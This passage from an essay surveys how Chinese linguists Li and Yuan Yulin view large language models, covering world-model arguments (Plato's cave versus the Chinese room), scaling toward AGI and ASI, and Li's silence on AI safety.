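Li did not say in either post whether language models understand language. His remarks on compression suggest he may think they do, since he credited models with capturing common sense and general patterns, but a person can believe models capture these things and still deny that they understand anything.

Another Chinese linguist, Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), took up the question directly in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么*, which introduced the ideas of Sutskever and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to readers of a Chinese journal of rhetoric. Yuan rejected the comparison of language models to the "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. He preferred to compare them to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of things. On this view, a language model has only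 descriptions but can use them to reconstruct an approximate model of the world.

Yuan tested the idea on sentences with the words for "table" and "hungry". He argued that a model can learn what people do with tables and how they behave when hungry without having a body, because text contains so much about both. One could reply that knowing what hungry people do is different from being hungry. Yuan claimed only that models can learn an approximate model of the world, but he thought this was enough to conclude that language models can lead to AGI, even if language is a tool for communication and not for thought.

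In February Li doubted that the existing scaling laws would be enough to reach AGI, and thought more breakthroughs would probably be necessary. He also asked whether they would be enough for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he described as AI that replaces human labour and dramatically raises productivity. Most people use the term for AI that far exceeds the best human minds, so his doubts were partly about economics. By March he hoped the two newer curves would keep rising and carry the field to AGI and eventually ASI, though he didn't predict a year for either.

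Li did not discuss safety, alignment or regulation in the two posts, which were about how far scaling would go. He did not say whether he considered advanced AI dangerous, and his hope of reaching superintelligence is not enough to show what he thought.

Li's material gave him several chances to discuss AI safety. In Chiao's translation, DeepSeek's researchers listed better reasoning and alignment with human values among the benefits of post-training, but Li discussed only the reasoning. Others who wrote about the same people did discuss safety. The commentary in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, which accompanies a transcript of the Berkeley talk, even calls Sutskever's work on compression a solution to the control problem, which is how to keep a powerful AI under human control. By the time Li cited Sutskever on the end of pre-training, Sutskever had left OpenAI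 and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.
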